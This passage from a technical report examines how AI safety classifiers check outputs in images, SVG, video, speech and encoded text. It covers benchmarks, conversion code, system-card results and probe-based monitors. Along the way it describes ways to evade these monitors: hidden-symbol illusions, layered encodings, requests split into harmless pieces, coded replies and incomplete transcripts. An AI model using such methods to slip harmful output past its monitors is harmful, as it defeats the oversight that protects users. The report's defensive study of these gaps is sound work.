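| ImageGuard | Picture | 20.4% | 1.0% | 19.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture and request | 43.0% | 0% | 43.0 |
| Shieldstral | Picture | 44.0% | 0% | 44.0 |

The best of these detectors missed more than half of the harmful pictures. A table of supported formats would not show this gap, because all of the detectors accept images. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless pictures at almost the same rate, which made its verdict close to useless for this kind of harm. It can classify images in general, but many of these pictures fall outside the categories it checks.

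Llama Guard 4's recall nearly tripled when it received the user's request along with the output. This is encouraging because a company checking its own assistant's output has the request. The benefit may be smaller in practice, since the benchmark's requests clearly state a harmful purpose, which real users might hide.

The researchers also tried general models as detectors, first asking them to apply a general safety policy. They then broke the judgement into parts, asking whether the picture contained relevant content, whether the harm was substantial and whether the picture helped cause it, with an exception for context that made the picture harmless. This raised the share of harmful pictures caught from 62.6% to 90.8% for GPT-5.4, and from 49.8% to 80.4% for Qwen3-VL, a much smaller open model. Neither flagged any of the harmless pictures.

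Those gains probably overstate what a company would get. The questions follow the same five categories of harm used to write the benchmark. The harmless pictures all came from one generator, GPT Image 2, while the harmful ones came from a larger group of generators. Finding 0 false positives in 200 pictures is still consistent with a true rate of about 1.5%, at which a service that makes millions of pictures would wrongly flag many harmless ones.

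FVH-Bench doesn't measure a gap between formats, because it didn't test the detectors on text versions of the same content. Some of these pictures would be hard to compare fairly with text. Five people rated 100 pairs of pictures and their text counterparts on how well each version would support the harmful purpose. They rated the pictures higher, especially for fabricated evidence and simulated screens. A forged certificate does more harm as a picture than as a list of the words on it, so a classifier that flags the picture and passes the words may be correct both times. For this kind of content, the comparison should be between two visual formats, such as an SVG and a PNG version of it.

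### Errors in the conversion

If converting an item to another format destroys its harmful meaning, the classifier is right to pass it, but the test will count a miss. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful items in both formats, but conversion has made a quarter of the SVG versions meaningless and it passes all of those. Its measured SVG recall will be 60%, and the publisher will see a 20-point gap even though the classifier catches harmful items equally well in both formats.

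Losses on this scale do happen. Wang and colleagues' *MTTM* cites a finding that 44% of the test cases from earlier automatic methods had changed meaning or broken grammar. When Zhang and colleagues tried translating requests into classical Chinese, about a quarter of the outputs were refusals by the translating model. In another case, the word for a pesticide was translated as a word for a sunshade, so the model under test answered a question about parasols.

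The opposite error makes the gap look too small. A program that turns a spoiler into an SVG drawing might also copy the spoiler's text into the file's title. A text classifier could then flag the file because of its title, and the publisher would conclude that the classifier can detect spoilers in drawings. The test files should contain only what the assistant's real files would contain.

Human checks help, but a good average can hide bad items. For their picture test, Wang and colleagues asked 20 people to rate 210 of the images, and the raters' average agreement that an image was toxic was 4.46 out of 5. That supports the set as a whole but doesn't show that every image was still readable, and one unreadable kind of image could produce a large and misleading gap.

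### Errors in the judging

Many tests use a language model to judge which items or replies are harmful. When Zhang and colleagues ran four different judges on the same saved replies, all four ranked the same condition as safer, but their estimates of the attack success rate differed by a factor of two to four. Their labels differed mainly on replies that had the outline of a harmful answer without the harmful details. In a wider count, the judges for harm and refusal labeled 5.2% of 5,000 replies as both harmful and refusals, because a model can refuse and then partly answer.

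A comparison between formats is less affected by this than an absolute figure is, as long as the same judge scores both formats. In FVH-Bench, the average scores from three AI judges correlated closely with human ratings on a sample of 300 pictures (0.89 to 0.94).

A worse problem arises when the judge has the same weakness as the classifier. If the publisher gives an AI judge the source code of an SVG, the judge may miss the gardener and label the drawing harmless. The drawing then drops out of the harmful set, so the classifier's failure to flag it isn't counted. The judge should get the rendered picture, even when the classifier gets only the code.

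Omni-UBench may contain errors of this kind. When an item had no usable label, Wang and colleagues had several language models label it. If the collection also lacked a text version of the harmful request, the models worked from a caption of the picture or a transcript of the audio. If a caption left out the harm, the models could have mislabeled the item. The researchers compared the process with human labels and corrected items on which the models disagreed, but models working from the same bad caption might all agree on the wrong label.

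Services also change over time. Zhang and colleagues ran 18 of their conditions on more than one day and found differences of up to 10 points, with a median of 2. If the publisher tests text in March and SVG in June, a gap of 5 points may come only from an update between the two tests. Testing both formats on the same day avoids this.

### Formats nobody has tested

None of these studies tested output classifiers on matched pairs of text and SVG, or on web pages, slide decks or spreadsheets. Results for PNG pictures can't substitute for tests on these formats. A company should record an untested format as "not measured".

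Classifiers also need to be tested on combinations of formats. Omni-UBench includes a collection called SIUO, in which the text and picture are harmless separately but harmful together. Average recall on SIUO was only 39%. A company that tested text and pictures separately, and found both results satisfactory, would miss this problem.

A company with 13 categories of harm and eight formats has 104 combinations to test, and 100 harmful and 100 harmless items for each would mean 20,800 checks. It could start with ten harmful items per combination, or 1,040 checks. A classifier that catches half of the harmful items in a combination would miss all ten less than once in a thousand times, so missing all ten strongly suggests that it catches fewer than half. The company can investigate those combinations first and save the larger samples for the ones where the classifier catches something.

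## Converting outputs to a common form before checking

A company can reduce those 104 combinations to 26 by converting all eight formats to plain text and bitmap images before its classifier checks them. Converting outputs to one or a few standard forms in this way is called canonicalisation. The company still has to test the converters, because the classifier never receives anything that a converter drops.

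### The procedure

Suppose the book-club assistant returns a slide deck about a detective novel. The publisher's software could handle it like this:

1. Identify the file type from the bytes, since the file's name may be wrong. A PowerPoint deck turns out to be a ZIP archive.
2. Unpack the archive into slides, speaker notes, pictures and recordings.
3. Decode anything in an encoding such as Base64.
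4. Convert each part into one or more views, meaning versions that the classifier can read. A slide might give two views, a picture of the slide and its text. A recording gives a transcript.
5. Check every view.
6. Deliver only what the software has checked.

A deck can contain a spreadsheet that contains a picture, so the software has to repeat the first five steps on whatever it unpacks:

```python
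def check(item, depth=0):
    if depth > 4:
        return "not checked"
    kind = identify(item)              # from the bytes, not the name
    if kind not in SUPPORTED:
        return "not checked"
    results = [classify(view) for view in make_views(item, kind)]
    results += [check(part, depth + 1) for part in unpack(item, kind)]
    if "flagged" in results:
        return "flagged"
    if not results or "not checked" in results:
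        return "not checked"
    return "clean"
```

The words `not results` are easy to leave out. Without them, a file that produced no views at all would come out as clean.

The depth limit stops the software from unpacking forever. If every container held ten more, four layers would contain 10,000 items. The software also needs limits on time and total size, because a small archive can expand until it fills the server's disk.

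When the software reaches a limit or a converter crashes, the result is "not checked", and the publisher needs a rule for handling it. The publisher could withhold the whole deck, or delete the part that couldn't be checked and tell the reader what is missing. Deleting is better for users when the problem is minor, such as an unusual font.

More views also mean more false positives. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless view with probability f, and its errors are independent, it flags at least one of k harmless views with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With f at 1%, a harmless artifact has a 5.9% chance of a false flag if it has six views and a 26% chance if it has 30. The real figures should be lower because views of the same artifact resemble each other, so the errors overlap. But the publisher may still have to raise the threshold for each view, which lowers recall.

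If a classifier can accept several views of an artifact at once, it should also check them together, so that it can catch a spoiler split between a slide and its notes.

### Video to frames, transcript and description

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a working system of this kind. Sora 2 generates video with synchronised sound. At its launch in September 2025, OpenAI ran each video's frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene through several safety models. OpenAI also checked the user's prompt before generation and could refuse the request. After generation, it could still block the video using classifiers for child abuse material and a "reasoning monitor", a multimodal model it had trained to reason about its content policies.

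The three views partly make up for each other's losses. The frames show what things look like, the transcript records the spoken words, and a description might connect events across frames, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it produces the descriptions. None of them would reliably preserve an off-screen scream or gunshot, and the card mentions no check on the sound itself.

OpenAI tested the system with thousands of hostile prompts that its testers had written. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, made to comply with requests instead of refusing them, and graded the videos. Then it measured how the checks performed at the output stage:

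| Kind of video | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

This design tests an output check well because the generator's own refusals can't inflate the score. The results are also better than the 87.3% recall of the picture check in Images 2.0, but the comparison is rough because the prompts were different. OpenAI blocked more harmful videos in the self-harm category than in any other, and also made the most false blocks there, which may mean that it set a stricter threshold.

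The figures combine all the views, so they don't show how much each one helps. Checking the transcript might catch a tenth of the harmful videos or almost none. A company building a similar system could measure each view's contribution by rerunning the test with one view removed at a time.

The company would also have to decide how many frames to check, as with animated GIFs. If something appears for only a fifth of a second, checking one frame per second has a 20% chance of capturing it. The company could also check a frame whenever the picture changes sharply, which would catch most brief insertions with little extra computation.

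A classifier that judges each frame separately misses the order of events, even if it checks every frame. A clip of the gardener putting a bottle down contains much the same frames as a clip of the gardener picking it up. Sending the classifier several frames together, in order, may let it tell the two clips apart.

### Speech to transcript

A transcript keeps the words but drops the voice, tone, music and background noise. Checking the transcript works well if the book-club assistant reads out the last chapter, but badly if it says "Oh, the gardener is *completely* innocent" in a sarcastic voice.

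ChatGPT's first voice mode chained three models, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. One turned the user's speech into text, another wrote a reply and the last read the reply aloud. Because the reply existed as text before it was spoken, an ordinary text classifier could check it before the user heard it, with no need to transcribe the audio. OpenAI later replaced the chain with a single model that produces speech directly, so the text for such a check had to come from another source.

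OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes transcribing both sides of spoken conversations, running an existing text classifier on the transcripts, and blocking replies in certain high-severity categories. OpenAI also restricted erotic and violent speech because hearing such content may affect people more than reading it. But that restriction relied on the transcript of what the *user* had said. According to a footnote, OpenAI hadn't designed it to cover nonverbal sounds such as screams or gunshots, though there was some evidence that the model refused requests for sound effects anyway.

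For some risks, OpenAI added checks on the sound itself. One classifier compared the model's voice with the preset voice the user had chosen and stopped the reply if they didn't match. The model had occasionally started imitating the user's voice during testing, which a transcript would not show. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 95% of its alarms were correct. OpenAI also built filters to block music.

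OpenAI's test of harmful speech, like its transcript check, could not detect harm in the tone of voice because it scored only the words. OpenAI converted written test prompts to speech, transcribed the model's spoken answers and scored the transcripts with a text classifier. The model's answers were safe 99% of the time in text and 100% in audio, or 95% and 93% according to a PDF version of the card from OpenAI. Either pair of figures suggests that the model's refusals carried over well from writing to speech.

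### What OpenAI says about checking GPT-Live

GPT-Live, which replaced that voice mode in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company checks what both the user and the model say "as the conversation unfolds". If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or end the call.

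OpenAI doesn't say whether these checks use the sound, a transcript or both. OpenAI's earlier *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) states that its classifiers assess "text, image, and audio content in real time", but they could be assessing audio by reading transcripts.

The test results in the GPT-Live card measure how safely the model replies, not how many harmful replies the checks stop, so they don't settle the question. The new models did at least as well as their predecessors on nearly all the tests. The main model's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the smaller model's score on sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95, but neither drop was statistically significant. OpenAI's testers also tried childlike voices and impersonation, two risks that would mostly not show up in a transcript, but they did so with the surrounding safeguards turned off, so those results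 don't measure the checks either.

The next version, GPT-Live-1.1, has mixed safety results. Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* reports that paying ChatGPT subscribers have had it as ChatGPT's voice since 15 October 2026, and that developers got access on 19 November. The developers' version did better than GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories, while the ChatGPT version did significantly worse in four. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* lists the four as sensitive content, users' mental health, emotional reliance on AI and violence. It adds that OpenAI ran at least some of its tests without the public versions' safeguards. Users may therefore be no worse off, but only if the live checks catch the extra harmful replies. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-Live don't include the recall of those checks.

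Live speech is hard to check before the user hears it. GPT-4o took 320 milliseconds on average to respond. If OpenAI had held back two seconds of audio for a classifier to check, replies would have taken about seven times as long to start. Checking the audio as it plays and interrupting the reply if needed avoids this delay, but the user will already have heard the beginning.

### A transcript that left out some of the speech

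Checking a transcript also assumes that it contains everything the user heard. *Bug Report*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a case where the transcript was apparently incomplete. The developer was building a shopping assistant for a research survey with gpt-realtime-2, an OpenAI voice model, through Microsoft's Azure service. A participant asked about protection plans for a device. The assistant listed six plans correctly, then offered to cancel the participant's subscription and gave an expiry date that nobody had mentioned.

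The logged transcript stopped after the list, at the word "I", while the audio continued for several more seconds. The software gave no warning or error. The developer saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing.

This is one user's account, and the post doesn't establish the cause, which could be the model, Azure or the developer's own software. The extra words were harmless. But if the account is accurate, a classifier checking that transcript would have let the extra words through without seeing them, and the log would have shown a normal reply.

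A company can run separate speech recognition on the audio it sends instead of relying on the text the voice model supplies. This takes time and money, and speech recognition makes mistakes. A cheaper precaution is to compare the length of the audio with the length of the text. People speak about two or three words a second, so several seconds of speech with no matching words should raise an alarm.

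### Vector graphics to pixels

An SVG file converted to pixels shows the drawing at only one size and one moment. To show the classifier the red circle in the earlier example, the converter could simulate a tap and make a second picture. That works for one circle, but a drawing with ten switches can have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different appearances.

The size of the converted picture also matters. If it is only 200 pixels wide, small print may become unreadable, even though a user can enlarge the original SVG and read every word. The publisher could convert the drawing at a large size and check it in sections, along with a smaller picture of the whole. It could also extract any text in the file and check that separately, which catches captions too small or faint to show up in the picture.

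Web pages need the same treatment, but a page's layout can also change on a phone, and its colours can change in dark mode. A screenshot taken in a wide window in light mode doesn't show what people using a phone or dark mode see.

### Pictures to text

Software can turn a picture into text by extracting its words or by describing what it shows. Extraction works well for a picture of a written shoplifting guide, because the harm is in the words, but it discards any drawings. A description keeps only the parts of a drawing that the describing model detects.

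Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested pictures of ordinary scenes, such as a forest or a desert, whose shapes also formed a slur or hate symbol. The hidden message is often easier to see from a distance. The researchers used an open image generator to combine 62 messages with 30 scenes, making 1,860 pictures. Three people checking the pictures spotted the message in 1,031 straight away and in another 540 only after the researchers had blurred or shrunk them. The researchers excluded the remaining 289 as failures.

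They gave the 1,571 successful pictures to six moderation classifiers and nine vision language models, which are language models that also accept images. They also tested plain pictures of the same slurs and symbols. The table shows the share that each system flagged, for all six classifiers and two of the better-known vision models:

| System | Plain slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden slurs | Hidden symbols |
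|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft image moderation | 0% | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Microsoft multimodal moderation | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

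The plain pictures make this table useful. We can learn little about illusions from Omni-moderation's low scores on hidden messages, because it doesn't check images for hate and missed nearly all the plain messages as well. By contrast, GPT-4o recognised every plain message as hateful but missed about 97% of the hidden ones.

Hints in the prompts didn't help much. Some prompts told the vision models to look for hidden patterns, and one took them through the picture step by step, but the best result from any model was about 10%. To test whether the models were failing to recognize hate or failing to see the hidden shape, Qu and colleagues made 260 similar pictures that each concealed a single digit and asked the models what they saw. No model got even 10% right. The models usually described the scene and overlooked the larger shape.

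These models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows a risk in converting pictures to text descriptions before checking them. If a model describes one of these pictures as a damaged building, a text classifier will correctly pass the description.

Changing the picture before checking it improved detection. The researchers tried blurring, shrinking, adjusting the contrast and outlining edges, among other methods. The best combination was a blur followed by histogram equalisation. The blur removes the leaves and bricks but keeps the large shape, and histogram equalisation spreads out the brightness levels to increase contrast. GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%.

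Those gains look very good, but they were measured only on hateful pictures. Qu and colleagues didn't report how often the same systems flagged harmless pictures after the change, and Q16 might just be flagging blurry, high-contrast images. A company that wants to use this method should test it on harmless illusions first. It should also keep checking the original picture, because a blur that reveals a large symbol will make small print unreadable.

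The team did include harmless illusions when it trained its own detector, using about 3,000 pictures, roughly half of them hateful. The best version caught 94.7% of the hateful pictures in the test set. Its precision of 93.1% implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. The training and test pictures came from the same collection, so many of the hidden messages were probably in both, and the detector might do worse on a symbol it hadn't seen.

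### Encoded text to plain text

Decoding loses almost nothing if the software picks the right decoder. The difficulty is knowing when to decode, and how many times.

AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* argues against trying to decode everything users send. A user can layer several encodings or put an encoded fragment inside an ordinary sentence. Searching for every possibility takes computing power and could cause false alarms on product codes, technical documents and programming examples, which often look encoded.

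AWS recommends letting encoded requests through and checking the model's reply instead. If the model understands an encoded question and answers in plain English, the output filter can read the answer regardless of the encoding the user chose. AWS acknowledges that users can get around this by asking for an encoded reply, so it offers a filter that blocks such requests, much as Anthropic trained its input classifier to do. Customers who want stricter protection can also block all encoded text in requests and replies.

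This argument makes sense for inputs, because harm missed there can still be caught later. Outputs get no later check, so a reply that the classifier can't read goes straight to the user.

An output may contain encoded data that nobody asked for, so blocking the request doesn't fully solve this. For example, a web page can store a picture as Base64, which the browser decodes automatically even though the user never mentioned Base64. The publisher's software should always decode data like this, because the user will see the result. The page marks such data so that the browser can find it, which makes it much easier for the publisher's software to locate than for a filter on user requests.

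Codes that a person would have to undo by hand are harder to handle because nothing in the file identifies them. If the software tries five decoders on a suspicious fragment, then all five on each result, and then once more, it makes up to 5 + 25 + 125, or 155, attempts per fragment. In practice, most attempts fail immediately and leave nothing further to decode, so the total is lower. A limit of two or three layers is probably reasonable for outputs, and the software can record anything that still looks encoded as "not checked".

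AWS's concern about false alarms applies more to blocking encoded text than to decoding it. Suppose a harmless product code has 16 random characters that also happen to be valid Base64. It decodes to 12 bytes, and the chance that all 12 are ordinary printable characters is (95/256)¹², or about 7 in a million. The software can therefore discard decoded text that contains unprintable characters. This test doesn't work for ROT13, which replaces each letter with another letter, so the software has to check whether the result contains real words.

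A complete ban on encoded text is simple and might suit the book club, whose readers have little need for such text. It would be a nuisance in a programming assistant, where encoded data has legitimate uses.

### Delivering the copy instead of the original

Step six in the procedure is to deliver only what the software has checked. If the software checks a converted copy and then sends the original, the user receives something the classifier didn't check. This can be tempting because the original is usually nicer to use.

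If the company checks a converted copy but sends the user the original file, the user may see something the classifier didn't, because the user's program may interpret the original differently from the converter (a parser differential). The original may also still contain scripts, as SVG files can. If the company sends the converted copy instead, the user opens the same file that the classifier checked. The user's program could still misread it, but a plain PNG file that the company's own software has just written leaves far less room for different interpretations.

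The company mustn't change the copy after checking it, for example by shrinking it to fit a phone, because the hidden slurs in the illusions become clearer when the picture gets smaller. Even if the copy stays the same, the user can step back from the screen and see a message that the classifier missed. Delivering the checked copy guarantees that the classifier received the same data as the user, though it may still have misclassified it.

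What the user loses depends on the artifact:

| Original | What the company could deliver | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Slide deck | Pictures of the slides | Editing, speaker notes, searchable text |
| Spreadsheet | A table of values | Formulas |
| Script that draws a chart | The chart | The ability to rerun it with new data |
| Encoded text | The decoded text | Direct use in a program that expects the code |
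| Spoken reply | New speech made from the checked text | Tone, singing, quick answers |

Most people who ask for a chart won't mind getting it without the script that produced it, but a programmer who asked for the script has no use for the chart alone. A company could deliver converted copies by default and deliver originals only in formats it can check thoroughly without conversion.

The last row is the old ChatGPT voice mode again, in which one model writes text and another reads it aloud, so the classifier gets the exact words before anyone hears them. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* presents the move away from such chains as an advantage, because they are slow and the hand-offs between models are brittle. Users seem likely to prefer the faster, more natural voice, so companies that sell voice assistants will probably have to check speech without converting between speech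 and text.

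## Detectors meant to work on any format

A company could use a detector that depends less on an artifact's format, instead of converting every artifact into something its classifier can read. Researchers have trained a single detector on several modalities, judged each output together with the request that led to it, and read the generating model's internal activity instead of its output.

### One guard for text, pictures, sound and video

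Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, presented a guard that accepts text, images, video and audio, alone or in combination. (This is not the team behind FVH-Bench.) They built it by further training Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that could already process all four modalities, to judge safety. OmniGuard has versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, a list of the rules the item breaks, and a written explanation.

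The training set had more than 210,000 examples, which the team took mostly from existing collections with safety labels. The explanations came from three other models acting as "teachers", one for text, one for pictures and video, and one for audio. Each teacher received an item with its correct label and had to explain why the label was right. OmniGuard then learned to reduce the sum of three errors:

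L = L(verdict) + L(categories) + L(explanation)

A teacher that is given the label will probably produce reasons for it even when it is wrong, so this method can pass on labelling mistakes along with convincing arguments for them.

About 60% of the training items were text and only 6% were pictures on their own, according to the paper's list of sources. Some of the audio also began as text, since the team had a synthetic voice read 10,000 written prompts.

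The main measure in the tests was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is more informative here than accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed for conversations about pictures, labeled every picture in all three image tests harmless. Its F1 was therefore 0, but its average accuracy was still 64% because most of the pictures were harmless.

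| Test | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before safety training | OmniGuard-7B | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, average of five tests | 66.6 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| Images, average of three tests | 56.3 | about 75 | 75.2 |
| Video, SafeWatch-Bench | 68.6 | 90.9 | 84.2 |
| Video, SafeSora | 64.3 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| Audio, WildGuard read aloud | 78.8 | 87.8 | 81.6 |
| Audio, MuTox | 30.8 | 43.7 | 38.7 |

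Safety training helped in every modality. On text and images, OmniGuard only matched the best general models, but those have 235 billion parameters, so OmniGuard should need much less compute to run. Some of the tests used AI outputs, including the generated clips in SafeSora, so they are more relevant to output classifiers than tests of requests alone.

The paper lists the same number of training and test items for each of its three image collections (8,109, 1,999 and 4,571). That may just be an error in the table, but if the team tested on pictures it had trained on, the image scores are too high.

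OmniGuard's F1 was only half as high on MuTox, a collection of speech labelled for toxicity, as on the WildGuard audio test. In the WildGuard test, a synthetic voice reads out written material, much as in the training set, so all the harm is in the words. A company whose assistant speaks would be wrong to treat the average of the two results as its audio score.

WildGuard appears in both the text and speech tests, but the two versions are not matched pairs because they evidently used different labels, perhaps for replies in one and requests in the other. OmniGuard's F1 and accuracy imply that at most about 380 of the 1,756 written items were harmful, while its results on the 1,756 spoken items imply that at least 680 were. OmniGuard's higher F1 on the spoken version (87.8, against 78.6 on the written one) is therefore not evidence that it handles speech better.

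The team also tested combinations, such as a picture with a question about it. It reported only accuracy on these, as it did for collections in which every item is harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would have got a perfect score. A more useful finding is that OmniGuard did better than the untrained model on all three combination tests, while a version trained on labels without explanations did worse than the untrained model on two of them. On single modalities, the explanations added only one or two points. They also take time to write, so OmniGuard is poorly suited to checking a reply while it streams.

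Broad coverage creates new opportunities for false alarms too, such as the harmless requests with jailbreak-like wording that the models in Omni-UBench often flagged.

### Leaving a modality out of the training

To see how OmniGuard handles a format missing from its training, Zhu and colleagues trained four more versions, leaving out text, images, video or audio in turn, and tested each version on every format.

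| Modality tested | F1 with that modality in training | F1 without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 | −3.4 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 | −1.5 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 | −2.3 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 | +0.5 |

Averaged over all four, F1 fell from 77.5 to 75.8. The paper gives 81.8 and 79.4, which match the table only if audio is left out. A drop of less than two points is a good result for a modality with no safety training, and it suggests that the guard had learned something about harm that isn't specific to one kind of signal.

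But the missing modality was left out only of the safety training. Qwen2.5-Omni could already process video, for example, and scored about 66 on the two video tests before that training. The remaining modalities also overlap with the missing one, since a video is a series of pictures and speech is mostly words. Removing text from the training even lowered the score on the read-aloud version of WildGuard. The text scores in this experiment are also about 11 points higher than in the main tests, for no stated reason, so the changes in score deserve more weight than the scores themselves.

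The experiment also tested modalities rather than formats. None of OmniGuard's 15 benchmarks is a collection of SVG files, web pages or scripts. To check the drawing of the gardener and the soup, the publisher would still have to send OmniGuard the source code as text or convert the drawing to pixels, and the tests don't show how well sending the source code would work. A direct test would be to train on prose and ordinary pictures, then measure recall on the same content as SVG.

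Verma and colleagues (2025) built a different system, also called *OMNIGUARD*, whose design suggests why the transfer might work. When a multimodal model processes a sentence and its translation, or a picture and its description, some of its layers produce similar numbers for both. Verma and colleagues look for the layers where matching items are most alike and unrelated ones are not, and train a small classifier on those layers. If harmful requests in English and Hindi produce similar numbers there, a classifier trained on one language should work on the other. Their system checks requests, so it too doesn't show whether the approach would work on a finished drawing or script.

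### Judging an output together with its request

Suppose a reader numbers the suspects in a novel from one to six and asks a book-club assistant for the culprit's number. The assistant's answer, "Four," is a spoiler, but no amount of training would let a classifier detect it from the reply alone, because the numbering is in the reader's message.

Anthropic's first system had this weakness, because one classifier checked the request and another checked the reply. Attackers got past it by scattering a request in harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in coded language. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which works like this:

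1. It reads the user's request and can block it immediately.
2. As the model writes, the system sends the classifier the reply in batches of tokens.
3. The classifier scores each batch in the light of the request and everything the model has written so far.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the reply stops.

The system stores the classifier's computations for earlier text, so the classifier doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. The team took its existing input classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, and applied it to the text after the request as well, without special training.

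Anthropic paid outside testers to attack this system and three others. The testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
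|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rate of successful attacks halved with the exchange classifier, but the counts are small. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries in the first two rows. If the two systems were equally strong, it would have 2 or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The time the attacks took is some further evidence that the exchange classifier is stronger. Four attacks on the older system got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

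All of these tests used text, and none included pictures, recordings or other files. Testers could invent any written code, so the tests included encodings missing from the classifiers' training, but the results are not broken down by encoding.

Checking the output together with the request should also help with other formats. FVH-Bench offers some evidence of this, since Llama Guard 4 caught far more of the harmful pictures when it also received the request. The request helps less when the harm comes from another source, as in the Lobe Chat flaw, where a hostile web page could plant the script while the user asked for something innocent. An exchange classifier for an assistant with tools should therefore also receive what the tools returned.

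### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the two classifiers it replaced, so the team used a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one. The first classifier can have many false positives because its flags only trigger a second check.

If the cheap check costs c₁ for each exchange, the better one costs c₂, and the system escalates a share r of the traffic, the average cost is:

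cost = c₁ + r × c₂

In the first version of the cascade, the smaller classifier was about a third the size of the better one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the better classifier's compute per input, c₂, is 1, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The smaller classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that because it runs on every input. To save much more, the team needed a first check that used almost no compute.

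### How an activation probe works

The model that writes the reply has already done a great deal of computation on the conversation. At every token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which software normally discards after use. A linear probe turns those numbers into a probability of harm:

z_t = w·a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, from one layer or from several joined together. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list w, sums the results and adds a constant b. The second line converts the total z_t to a number between 0 and 1. Training finds good values for w and b.

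Probes take very little compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Scores at single tokens are erratic, and one false alarm is enough to cut off a live reply. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the score over the last 16 tokens:

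z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −4 and a stray one scores 8. On its own, the stray token would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average across all sixteen is −3.25, which gives about 4%.

On live replies they used an exponential moving average instead:

s_t = λ × s_(t−1) + (1 − λ) × z_t

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old scores lose weight. The software has to store only the last value of s instead of the last 16 scores.

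Smoothing works well for weapon-making instructions, which run to many sentences, so the average has time to rise. It can miss a spoiler like "The gardener did it", which takes only a handful of tokens. The book-club publisher might need a shorter window or a short delay before each sentence appears.

The training labels cause another problem, because they apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two replies both begin "The detective gathered everyone in the library", and only one goes on to name the murderer. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% during that harmless opening, since half of the replies that start this way turn out to be spoilers. The team instead multiplied the error at each token by a weight:

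u_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange, and the team set τ to 1, so a token with an average score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the spoiler itself a high one. A confident high score anywhere in a harmless reply brings a heavy penalty, which is right for a system where one alarm ends the reply.

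On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, a probe with both smoothing and weighting missed fewer attacks than a probe with only one of them. The best probes read every layer and missed about 1.4% of attacks. They missed fewer than the cascade's small classifier and almost as few as its larger one, but flagged more harmless science questions.

A saved set of attacks can't show how well a probe works against people who are trying to beat it. Anthropic made the same point about an earlier version in 2025. It found that a linear probe could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, but called for tests with attackers who adapt.

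### Results of the combined system

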